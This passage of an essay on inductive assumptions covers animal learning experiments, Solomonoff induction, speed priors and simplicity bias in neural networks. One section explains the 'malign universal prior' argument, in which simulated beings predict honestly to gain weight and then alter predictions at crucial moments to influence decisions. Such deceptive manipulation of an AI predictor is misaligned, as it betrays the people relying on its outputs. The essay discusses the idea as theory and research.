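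A learner that only counted how often events occur together would have avoided both cues, since both had come before the punishment. The result also can't be explained by rats noticing tastes more than lights, because the shocked rats learned about the light and noise. Garcia (1981) recalls that the experiment gave the same pattern when repeated with food pellets. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid a certain taste. The original study lacked important controls. For example, illness might make a rat wary of any strong taste, even if the rat has not connected the taste with the illness. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, later research addressed these gaps.

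Rats more readily associate illness with something they tasted than with something they saw or heard. This is a good assumption for wild rats, because bad food causes illness and flashing lights do not. It would mislead a rat in a laboratory where lights signaled poison.

Hummingbirds assume that they should go elsewhere after feeding from a flower, since it is now empty and refills slowly. Cole, Hainsworth and colleagues (1982), in *Spatial Learning as an Adaptation in Hummingbirds*, tested eight birds with artificial flowers. In each trial, a bird fed from a single flower on the left or right, then about ten seconds later chose between two flowers, one in each position, only one of which held food. In the "stay" task the food was in the same position as before, and in the "shift" task it was in the other. Four birds learned to stay and then to shift, and the other four learned them in the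 opposite order. Training on each task was meant to continue until a bird chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time on three days in a row.

All eight birds learned to shift faster than they learned to stay. The slowest bird took 200 trials to learn to shift, while the fastest took 282 to learn to stay. On the first day the birds shifted about twice as often as they stayed, whichever task they had. They had been caught in the wild, so they might have picked up this habit from real flowers. But the difference in learning speed remained in the second task, when both groups had been trained on the opposite rule and started out choosing correctly about a third of the time. The birds that now had to shift took 145 trials on average. Those that had to stay needed at least 688, and one still had not succeeded after 790.

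Other nectar-feeding birds and honeybees also learn to shift more easily than to stay, but not all nectar drinkers have this bias. *Win-Shift and Win-Stay Learning in the Rainbow Lorikeet (Trichoglossus haematodus)* (Sulikowski and Burke, 2011) reports no bias in either direction in a parrot that drinks nectar but can live without it.

The hummingbird resembles an anti-inductive learner, because finding food in one place makes it less likely to expect food there. Each visit uses up food, like drawing from an urn without replacement. Emptied flowers have stayed empty for a while throughout the species' history, so the bird's assumption fits a pattern that does continue. Seven of the eight birds also eventually learned to return, unlike the learner that is certain of the inverted rule and never changes its mind. Cole and colleagues expected the bias to disappear where a visit does not noticeably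 deplete the food, such as at a large patch of flowers.

Researchers have to infer what conditions the ancestors of rats and hummingbirds faced. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens controlled those conditions in fruit flies by breeding them for 40 generations. In some populations, smell reliably signalled the bitter chemical quinine and colour did not, while in others colour was the reliable signal. Their model predicted that flies would evolve to learn best from whichever cue had been reliable. Some populations came to learn about smell better than colour, and others the reverse, according to the news site of Dunlap's university (UMSL, 2014). The review *Origins of Knowledge* treats this as evidence that the reliability of associations in a species' past shapes what it learns easily.

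The flies are the strongest evidence that selection can fit inductive assumptions to an environment, because the experimenters chose how the populations' histories differed. They also show how quickly those assumptions can diverge. Both kinds of population still learned from experience but differed in which experiences they learned from most easily.

### Can evolution explain abstract reasoning?

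Selection does not obviously shape mathematical or logical reasoning the way it shapes our perception of tastes and flowers. In the discussion on Leiter Reports, Pendaran Roberts argued that Hoffman's position undermines itself. If selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, it might also favour useful reasoning over correct reasoning, and then nobody should trust the mathematics behind the theorem.

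The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga had already made a broader argument of this kind. He accepts that evolution may have occurred, but argues against combining it with naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Selection acts on behaviour, and a belief affects behaviour only together with desires, so a false belief can produce the right action. In his example, a prehistoric man named Paul wants to pet a tiger but believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Plantinga concludes that, given naturalism and evolution, the probability that human faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. He argues that anyone who accepts both therefore has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including those two.

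In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), Plantinga illustrates this with a creature that has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true. The chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸. But this calculation treats beliefs like coin tosses, the same assumption that makes learning impossible in the no-free-lunch theorems. A creature forms many beliefs by the same few methods, so those beliefs tend to be true or false together.

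Paul's odd belief also works only in a narrow range of situations. If he applies it to dogs and wants to pet one, he will run away from it. If he wants to keep a child away from the tiger, he may tell the child to stand still. Each of his mistakes would be harmless only if he had a matching desire in every situation where he used the belief. The payoff-tuned frog had the same difficulty with a second task.

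Another of Plantinga's examples is harder to answer. Suppose that people believe everything is a witch, so that instead of thinking "this tree has ripe fruit" they think "this tree-witch has ripe fruit". All such beliefs are false, but they lead to the same actions as the true ones, so no practical task would expose the error. Selection can therefore fail to remove a false theory of what things are, as long as the theory makes the right distinctions. People with and without this belief would make the same predictions about fruit, so they could share many inductive assumptions while disagreeing about what the world contains.

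People are fairly reliable about which conclusions follow from which premises, even though no one can see or touch logical truths. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* (2013), the philosopher Joshua Schechter considers whether natural selection could account for this reliability. The proposed explanation is that correct deductive reasoning gave human ancestors a heritable advantage. Schechter examines several arguments that no such explanation could work even in principle and concludes that they all fail, but this leaves open whether evolution actually happened that way.

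For example, a hunter might know that the deer are in one of two valleys and find the first one empty. A hunter who concludes that they are in the second valley will eat more often than one who keeps searching the first. The same rule applies to predators, water and missing children, so a creature that reasoned badly would do worse at many different tasks. Logical truths could not have been otherwise, so no ancestors lived in a world with a different logic, but selection only requires creatures that reason differently in the same world.

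Everyday tasks do not test every logical principle. In classical logic, every statement is either true or false. Mathematicians called intuitionists reject this as a general rule for infinite collections, though they accept it where a finite check could settle the question. Classical logicians and intuitionists would both send the hunter to the second valley. Hunting never depends on how one reasons about infinite collections, so the hunter's survival gives no reason to expect other intelligent species to take the same side.

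## Simple by whose measure?

Two learners can follow the same logic and prefer simple hypotheses, yet disagree about which hypothesis is simpler. The best-known attempt at a neutral measure is program length, which Solomonoff's universal prior uses to weight every hypothesis a computer could work out. But program length depends on the programming language, so each language has its own universal prior. Learners with different universal priors must agree on most questions once they have seen enough answers, but they can still disagree completely about the next question.

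### What the universal prior guarantees

If the shortest program for the true process is K digits long, the universal prior gives the process a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. By Sterkenburg's bound on the cost of a low starting weight, for any data

loss of the universal predictor ≤ loss of someone who knew the true process + K

with losses in bits and a small constant left out. If K is 1,000, the average cost of not knowing the process is at most a thousandth of a bit per observation after a million observations. If the process involves no chance, the predictor can give the correct next digit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, since each such occasion costs at least one bit.

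Laplace's rule has no comparable guarantee for exact laws. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) discusses the case of black ravens. After 1,000 black ravens, a learner using Laplace's rule gives a 99 per cent probability that the next ten will be black, but only 0.1 per cent that the next million will be, and zero that an endless run will be. One repair is to reserve half the prior probability for "every raven is black", which makes that law about 99 per cent probable after 100 black ravens. But someone might equally want to be able to confirm that the proportion of black ravens is exactly 1/2, or 1/π. The universal prior gives some weight to every proportion that a program can calculate, so it can come to favour any of them.

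### Translating between languages

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) invents a version of Python in which a programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Writing a program directly in this language makes it nearly ten times as long, but a programmer can avoid this with `exec`, a command that runs quoted text as a program. The programmer types `exec` with each letter repeated ten times, then puts an ordinary Python program in brackets and quotation marks. This adds about 44 characters, however long the program is.

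The invariance theorem generalises this trick. Any general-purpose language can express an interpreter for any other, meaning a program that reads and runs the other language's programs. If an interpreter for language B takes c digits in language A, then for every string x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where K_A and K_B are the Kolmogorov complexities of x in the two languages. The same interpreter limits how far the priors can differ. As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, the prior based on A gives every string at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the prior based on B gives it. If c digits are enough for an interpreter in each direction, the total log losses of the two universal predictors never differ by more than c bits, however long the data.

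The constant need not be small. Xu lists programs for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The programs are 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes long, depending on the programming language, so the longest and shortest differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits.

### A hundred bits of disagreement

With c = 100, one language could have "green" as a basic word, so that "all emeralds are green" takes 50 digits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 150. Another could have "grue" as the basic word, with the lengths reversed. The two priors then differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on each hypothesis. If no other hypotheses matter, each learner favours the hypothesis that is shorter in its own language by about 10³⁰ to one.

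Every emerald examined before the date in the definition of "grue" fits both hypotheses, so even a million of them don't change the odds, and the two learners make the same predictions. For the first emerald examined after the date, the green learner is practically certain of green and the grue learner of blue. If the emerald is green, the grue learner loses 100 bits on that single prediction. That puts it as far behind the green learner as the theorem allows, and the two agree afterward.

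A learner can also spread the loss over several mistakes. If it gives green a 1 per cent chance and the emerald turns out to be green, it loses 6.6 bits. A learner that starts 100 bits behind can therefore make this mistake at most 15 times if its rival is nearly certain of green throughout.

| Questions whose answers both learners have seen | Largest possible average gap in log loss, if c = 100 |
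|---|---|
| 1 | 100 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit |
| 10,000 | 0.01 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 bits |

One bit is the gap between being certain of the right answer and giving it a probability of one half. Learners are therefore forced to agree when they face the same series of questions, find out the answers, and the number of answers is much larger than c. Even then, the bound applies only to the average gap, and the emeralds show that learners with a tiny average gap can still disagree completely about the next case. Nothing forces them to agree on the first questions in a new field, on rare events, or on questions whose answers never arrive.

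Selection has the same limits. In a betting market, a trader who thinks in terms of grue would do as well as one who thinks in terms of green until the date in grue's definition, so traders would have no competitive reason to drop "grue" before then. After that date, the grue trader would lose all but about 10⁻³⁰ of their relative wealth.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth calls machines "gruesome" if they treat a row of zeros followed by ones as simpler than an endless row of zeros. Defenders of the universal prior reply that all its versions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Neth grants this for the sake of argument but points out that convergence gives no reason to expect green rather than grue emeralds after any particular number of observations.

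A natural choice of language would help. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to find one. Müller imagined machines simulating one another, with a simulation more likely when its interpreter is shorter, and looked for a stable set of probabilities over the machines, but none exists. Another proposal is to allow only languages that have a short interpreter in some reference language, but then somebody has to choose the reference language.

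### When a learner chooses what it sees

The invariance theorem applies to predictors that see the answer whatever they predict. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter prove that no such theorem holds for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

Leike and Hutter's proof starts from any fixed behaviour that a computer can carry out. They then choose a language whose prior, which they call dogmatic, gives more than half its weight to one peculiar world. This world is like the ordinary one as long as the agent keeps to the prescribed behaviour, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An obedient agent sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary world, so no observation lowers the peculiar world's weight. The agent will disobey only if it expects almost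 no reward from obeying.

For example, if an agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and the prescribed behaviour gets only every third digit right, the agent keeps following that behaviour and earns an average of one third per digit, although tossing a coin would earn one half. The rigged language needs only two or three extra digits to run a program from the ordinary language, so a short interpreter in that direction does not prevent the problem. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids it, because threats about later rewards do not affect its choices.

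Extra exploration helps other agents, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes. But Leike and Hutter warn that one well-known exploration method requires actions that the agent expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Rivals that explore might still drive out a dogmatic agent, even though its experience would never change its beliefs.

### Predictors that a computer can run

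No computer can calculate the universal prior, so real learners can only approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that approximation removes the guarantee of convergence. Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that every learner a computer can run has a blind spot, a sequence that some program can print but to which the learner gives probability zero. Different learners can have different blind spots.

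In an example based on one of Neth's, one learner treats every digit as a fair coin toss, while another gives half its prior probability to coin tosses and half to an endless row of zeros. If the data are all zeros, then after ten digits the second learner gives the next zero a probability of 0.9995, while the first still gives it one half. The gap in their total losses then grows by nearly a bit with every digit, without limit. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if two priors disagree about which events have probability zero, at least one of the priors must give some probability to shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

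If all approximations to the universal prior were required to ignore the same patterns, they would converge. But they would converge only because of that requirement, and the universal prior was supposed to need no such assumption.

Neth shows that convergence is not guaranteed, which is weaker than showing that real learners will diverge. The coin-tossing learner is an extreme case because it cannot learn anything. Two learners that run on a computer can each give the other's whole method of prediction a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and their total losses can then never differ by more than 100 bits. Learners that give enough weight to each other's methods must therefore still predict about equally well on data they share.

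Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses the diagonal argument to show that powerful predictors must be complicated. A program that runs a predictor and prints the opposite of each prediction is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n digits must be at least roughly n digits long. The result also holds for measures of complexity that count time or memory, since reversing a digit takes almost no extra of either.

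Legg also proves that a predictor of little more than n digits is enough. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n digits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to n digits in parallel until that many have printed enough digits, then follows one that matches the data so far. The predictor cannot work out the stored number from the sequence, so the designer has to supply it.

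Legg's result removes one reason to expect convergence. If good predictors had to be short, there would be few of them, and separate searches might find the same one. Long predictors can be far more numerous, because there are about 2ⁿ programs of n digits. But the result concerns predictors that can learn every simple sequence, and survival requires learning only those that occur. A short predictor can also handle some very complicated data. For example, one that looks for repeating blocks will eventually learn any repeating sequence, even if the block is a million random digits long.

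### Limits on time and memory

Every physical learner has limited time and memory, and these limits might create a shared measure of simplicity. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people could converse with aliens able to build spaceships, if the aliens wanted to cooperate, because such aliens would have faced the same limits and found many of the same ideas.

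Part of the argument is that learning requires a compact way to represent the world. Fifty features can be combined in about a quadrillion ways, so a creature that remembered scenes only as wholes would almost never see the same one twice. To learn from experience, it would need some way of dividing the world into objects that recur. Minsky expected aliens to need symbols for objects, causes and goals for similar reasons.

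Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, searched through simple processes by examining the smallest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a short list of rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one longer each time.

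Minsky concluded that evolving minds will come across arithmetic early and find no close alternative to it. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent again, the numbers have new names but the same properties.

Minsky used the same reasoning to answer the worry that one person's "green" might mean another's "blue". He thought that one of the two meanings would probably be vastly more complicated, and that both people would build the simpler one first. This argument would also rule out grue, but only for learners whose machinery makes the same meaning simple. Two human brains are alike in this respect, but a brain and a computer may not be. His experiment also depended on a language, since the rules of Turing machines determined which processes came first. The physical limits he describes narrow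 the range of languages a creature could use, but not to a single one.

Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". He thought they might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are still concerned with surviving and controlling their surroundings. He thought they must fail for complicated ideas, which have many variants. He also warned against trusting our sense of what is simple. Standing on two feet feels easy because people have complex machinery for it, and some aliens might find it astonishing.

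A more exact way to include time is the speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

weight = 2⁻ᵖ / t

where p is the program's length in digits and t is the number of steps it takes to print the data. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra digit. Suppose one program has 100 digits and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, while another has 120 digits and takes 2¹⁰ steps, about a thousand. The universal prior favours the shorter program by about a million to one, but this speed prior favours the faster one by about a thousand to one. Two learners that both value simplicity can therefore rank the same pair of hypotheses in opposite orders, depending on whether they count time.

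Filan and colleagues prove that their predictor learns any sequence that a program can print in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. The number of errors grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of that length. But calculating the predictions can take far longer than any such power, so the method is not practical either.

The speed prior still depends on the choice of language, since Filan and colleagues must first fix a reference machine. Counting steps adds another source of variation, because an operation that takes one step on one machine may take thousands on another. Time limits push all learners away from slow hypotheses, but which hypotheses are slow can still depend on a learner's hardware.

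### Is the universal prior "malign"?

Taken literally, the universal prior's preference for short programs can lead to conclusions most people find bizarre. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings in other universes could control some of the prior's predictions, and Xu sets out the argument in detail.

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and an important decision depends on the prediction. One hypothesis simulates our universe from the beginning and picks out the camera. The prior ignores running time, so simulating a whole universe can take fewer digits than describing a small part of it. Picking out the camera is likely to take many more digits than simulating the universe.

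A rival hypothesis simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. Xu guesses that specifying such a universe, and a rule for reading a string of digits from some part of it, would take 10 to 1,000 bytes. The beings may work out that people elsewhere rely on the universal prior, and arrange their surroundings so that the digits match what the camera records. The hypothesis then gains weight because it predicts well. At a crucial moment, the beings change the digits to influence the decision.

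The beings can also concentrate on the cases that interest them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a language in which the beings' own universe has a short description, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all other cases would multiply the beings' weight in the remaining ones by between 10⁹ and 10¹², an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. The ordinary hypothesis has no such advantage in locating the camera.

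One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and later deceives must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu replies that nobody has to write the deception into the program, since the beings decide on it themselves. Beings with opposing aims might cancel out one another's influence, but the simplest of their universes could outweigh the rest. Simulating everyone who uses the prior might also take too much computation for them. Xu treats this as an open empirical question.

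In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Michael Cohen doubts that the beings could act on their plan, because they cannot observe which part of their universe the program reads out and can guess it no better than chance. Christiano answers, in a comment on Cohen's post, that they need not know. They could send the same message in many conspicuous ways at once, such as in the pattern of star-sized clumps of matter. Christiano thinks a simple rule is more likely to pick up one of these signals than the readings of an arbitrary camera.

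Wyeth once dismissed Christiano's malign prior argument but now finds no obvious logical flaw in it (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). Wyeth thinks the argument exploits a weakness in the universal prior, which does not include the assumption that its user is part of the world. People take it for granted that whoever is making a prediction is somewhere in the universe, with a body or a computer. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis needs extra digits to encode this information, and one that describes a universe full of intelligent beings may need only a few.

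Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, and contain enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a lot about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis would also lose weight each time an important moment passed without interference. A strict limit on running time would exclude most simulated civilisations, but a reader of Wyeth's post objects that it would usually exclude our universe too, because simulating it takes so much computation.

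## Why do neural networks prefer simple rules?

A neural network's design determines which rules are easy to represent, much as the choice of programming language does for the universal prior. Most networks that engineers use generalise from their examples using fairly simple rules, although they could represent far more complicated ones. In an experiment recounted by Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, networks took not much longer to learn random labels for a set of photographs than to learn the correct ones. A network that can memorise random labels could also fit the correct labels with countless rules that fail on new photographs, so it is surprising that training seldom produces one of those rules.

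Neural networks prefer simple rules largely because most settings of a typical network's internal numbers produce simple ones, so training is likely to find one. But this preference depends on components that engineers chose, and what is simple for a network can be quite different from what is simple for a person.

### Random weights and simple functions

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results to a fixed offset, and passes the total through an activation function. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each −1 or 1, and its activation function gives 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible rules for turning two such inputs into a 0 or a 1. If we draw the two weights and the offset at random from between −1 and 1, the rules have these probabilities:

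| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores at least one input, such as "always 1" | 6 | 1/12 |
| Treats one of the four input pairs differently from the rest, such as "1 only if both inputs are 1" | 8 | 1/16 |
| Compares the inputs, such as "1 if they differ" | 2 | 0 |

The simplest rules are the most common. A single neuron cannot compute the last two rules, but a network of several layers can, because each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as input.

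Valle Pérez and colleagues use the term "parameter–function map" for the correspondence between a network's weights and the rule, or function, it computes. They studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons each and one yes-or-no output. Its activation function was the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random settings of the weights would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

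Some functions appeared repeatedly. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), so the most common one turned up about once in 89 draws and the tenth about once in 890. If the same formula holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their lists of 128 outputs.

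*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains the general principle with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey hitting M keys at random types the thousand digits 010101… with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey needs only the 21 characters of `print "01" 500 times;`, which have probability 1/M²¹. Similarly, a simple function constrains a network's weights less than a complex one, so more settings of the weights produce it.

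The mathematical version is an upper bound on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The bound implies that any function a network strongly favours must be simple, but it does not prove that the network favours any functions over others.

### Weakening the preference

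A correlation between simplicity and success might have some other cause, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, directly varied the strength of the preference for simple functions. In ReLU networks, this preference barely changes with the spread of the random weights, so they used a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs and tanh, an S-shaped activation function. As they increased the spread from 1 to 8, the preference weakened.

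The networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then were tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong preference for simple functions made far fewer errors than those with a weak one. They usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the others learned one that was too complex. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

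The weaker preference was still enormous by ordinary standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), for some constant α, then together they have a probability proportional to

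2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The network with the strong preference was close to this. If α is slightly lower, at 0.9, functions with 100 more bits of complexity are together about 1,000 times as likely as the simpler ones, so a random setting of the weights will usually give a complex function.

Mingard and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to predict which functions training would produce. The prior is the probability that random weights produce a function, and the likelihood is the chance that the function fits all the training examples. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs will fit 64 random examples with probability of about 0.9⁶⁴, or one in 850. The predictions closely matched the functions that networks learned by stochastic gradient descent. This is the usual training method, and it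 repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. In this small system, most of the preference for simple functions was therefore present before training.

Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the likelihoods for images, but the pattern was similar. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, test errors rose as they increased the spread of the weights or the number of layers. When they made the digit task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels, the networks with the stronger preference for simple rules lost some of their advantage. They present this as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that training introduces.

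### Language models and tables of data

Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in the language model GPT-3. They generated number sequences from formulas containing addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, as it does under the universal prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

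GPT-3 might have acquired this preference from human writing, so the results for untrained models are more informative. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and had it generate sequences of ten binary symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0, 0, 0… has complexity 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1… has complexity 2. Simple sequences were exponentially more common than complex ones, although the model had never seen any text. Trained versions of GPT-2 had an even stronger preference for simple sequences.

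They also tested convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images and which apply the same weights to every small patch of neighbouring pixels. The data were tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other. The networks still predicted new rows well. A guarantee based on compression explains most of this success. With probability at least 1 − δ,

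error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples and K is the length in bits of the compressed network. A network that compresses to 10,000 bits after training on a million examples will, with 99 per cent probability, have an error rate on new cases at most six percentage points above its training error. For the tables, the guarantee came close to the errors that the networks actually made.

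### Did engineers select the preference?

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) show in *Neural Redshift* that not every possible network favours simple rules, so selection could play a part in the preference. They gave random weights to networks of many designs and plotted each network's output as a greyscale picture. They measured complexity mainly by frequency, meaning how rapidly the output rises and falls as the inputs change.

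ReLU networks produced smooth pictures whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activation functions, more layers and larger weights made the pictures much more intricate. Two other common components, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network), also made functions simpler. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, made functions more complex. The number of neurons in each layer made no difference. The same components matter in untrained GPT-2 models, which generated more complex sequences when Teney and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with tanh or sine.

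They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its pictures looked like random noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but the network did not generalise, so it was useless in practice.

Some tasks need more complexity than the standard designs favour. In one test, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the label changes as the sum increases. A ReLU network learned only the version with 10. In the other two versions, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the size of the signals was tuned.

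*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses training to design the activation function itself. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusts that function to improve results on examples the network has not seen.

| Task | Effect of a specially learned activation function |
|---|---|
| Sorting small images into classes | Almost no improvement over ReLU |
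| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Clear improvement, from more complex functions |
| Predicting from 16 tables of real data | Networks caught up with decision trees, which usually beat ReLU networks |
| Adding numbers and taking the remainder | Learning about ten times as fast |

A single activation function trained on 22 arithmetic tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

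The results for tables are compatible with those of Goldblum and colleagues. A preference for simplicity is enough to make a network useful on tables, but how strong it should be differs from one table to another. In many tables, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label. Even among image tasks, some may need a stronger preference for simplicity than others. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines these differences.

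Teney and colleagues think researchers arrived at the standard components by trial and error, largely by improving results on images. This would be selection for an inductive assumption, even if nobody intended it. The image results support this view. When the outer loop started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smoother function that engineers already used widely. But when it started from a flat line, it found wave-shaped functions that engineers seldom use and that did equally well, so success on images did not require the familiar design.

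However, some preference for simplicity seems to arise almost by default. Even Mingard's network with the weaker preference strongly favoured simple functions. Most parameter–function maps may favour simple functions to some degree, and engineers may have kept the designs that do so strongly enough to be useful.

### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

Biology has a similar puzzle, since symmetric structures are much more common in living things than among all possible structures. Johnston and colleagues argue that natural selection need not have favoured symmetry, because random mutations produce simple forms more often than complex ones.

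One test of this used a computer model in which each genome encodes a set of square tiles that stick together to form a shape. Selection rewarded shapes made of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. Only 17 of them belong to the two most symmetric classes, yet these 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the population. Selection cannot explain this symmetry, because irregular shapes were just as fit. Symmetric shapes need fewer different instructions, so more genomes produce them and they arise sooner by mutation.

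The same pattern appears in real molecules. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 protein complexes and found that those with few kinds of connection between their parts were by far the most common. RNA strands with 30 units can fold into about three million patterns, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. Random sequences reproduced the frequencies in the database fairly well.

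The neuroscientists Ocklenburg and Mundorf replied that asymmetry can be useful, especially in brains. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, agree, and add that symmetry is only a special case of simplicity. They predict that early forms in evolution should be simpler than later ones, for which selection has had more time to find rare but better variants. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a preference for simplicity in biomorphs, the branching figures Richard Dawkins created to illustrate evolution, but says that clear evidence from the development of real organisms will be harder to get. Johnston and colleagues also expect this preference to be weak for traits that depend on many genes, so it may explain little about how animals learn.

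In their model, the procedure that turns genomes into shapes is fixed, and selection acts only on the shapes. Engineers of neural networks can also change the procedure itself, by replacing one activation function with another. Networks that survive competition may therefore favour simple rules partly because such rules are easy to find and partly because earlier competition removed designs that made them hard to find. Either cause can produce the preference in networks that reason nothing like humans.

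### Simple for a network but not for a person

A network's preference for simple rules can lead it to rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. In 2024 experiments by Teney and colleagues, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour. During training, both the digit and the strength of the colour indicated the correct answer. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour and did badly when only the digit was informative. Networks with a moderate preference learned the digits best, and accuracy fell again in networks that preferred overly complex rules.

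The 2025 experiments joined digits to small photographs in the same way. A standard ReLU network used only the digits. When only the photograph revealed the answer, the network was right about 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Learned activation functions could make it rely more on either part of the image, but with enough training, networks again relied mainly on the simpler features.

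People who have read digits for years might find a digit more obvious than its colour, even though recognising the digit takes much more computation. In the remainder task, a person can state the rule in one sentence and a programmer can write it in one line, but a ReLU network that has fitted the examples still fails to find it. These networks therefore favour a kind of simplicity that differs from a person's and somewhat from the universal prior's. It resembles smoothness more than short description length, and a different activation function can change it.

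Some researchers have responded by recommending the opposite assumption for hard problems. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, and engineers have struggled with them for decades, so an easy solution probably depends on superficial features. It proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts. If that network does well on a supposedly hard task, the data probably contain a shortcut. This anti-Occamian assumption is sensible because it applies only where there is independent evidence that the true rule is complex.

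### When the simpler solution is less accurate

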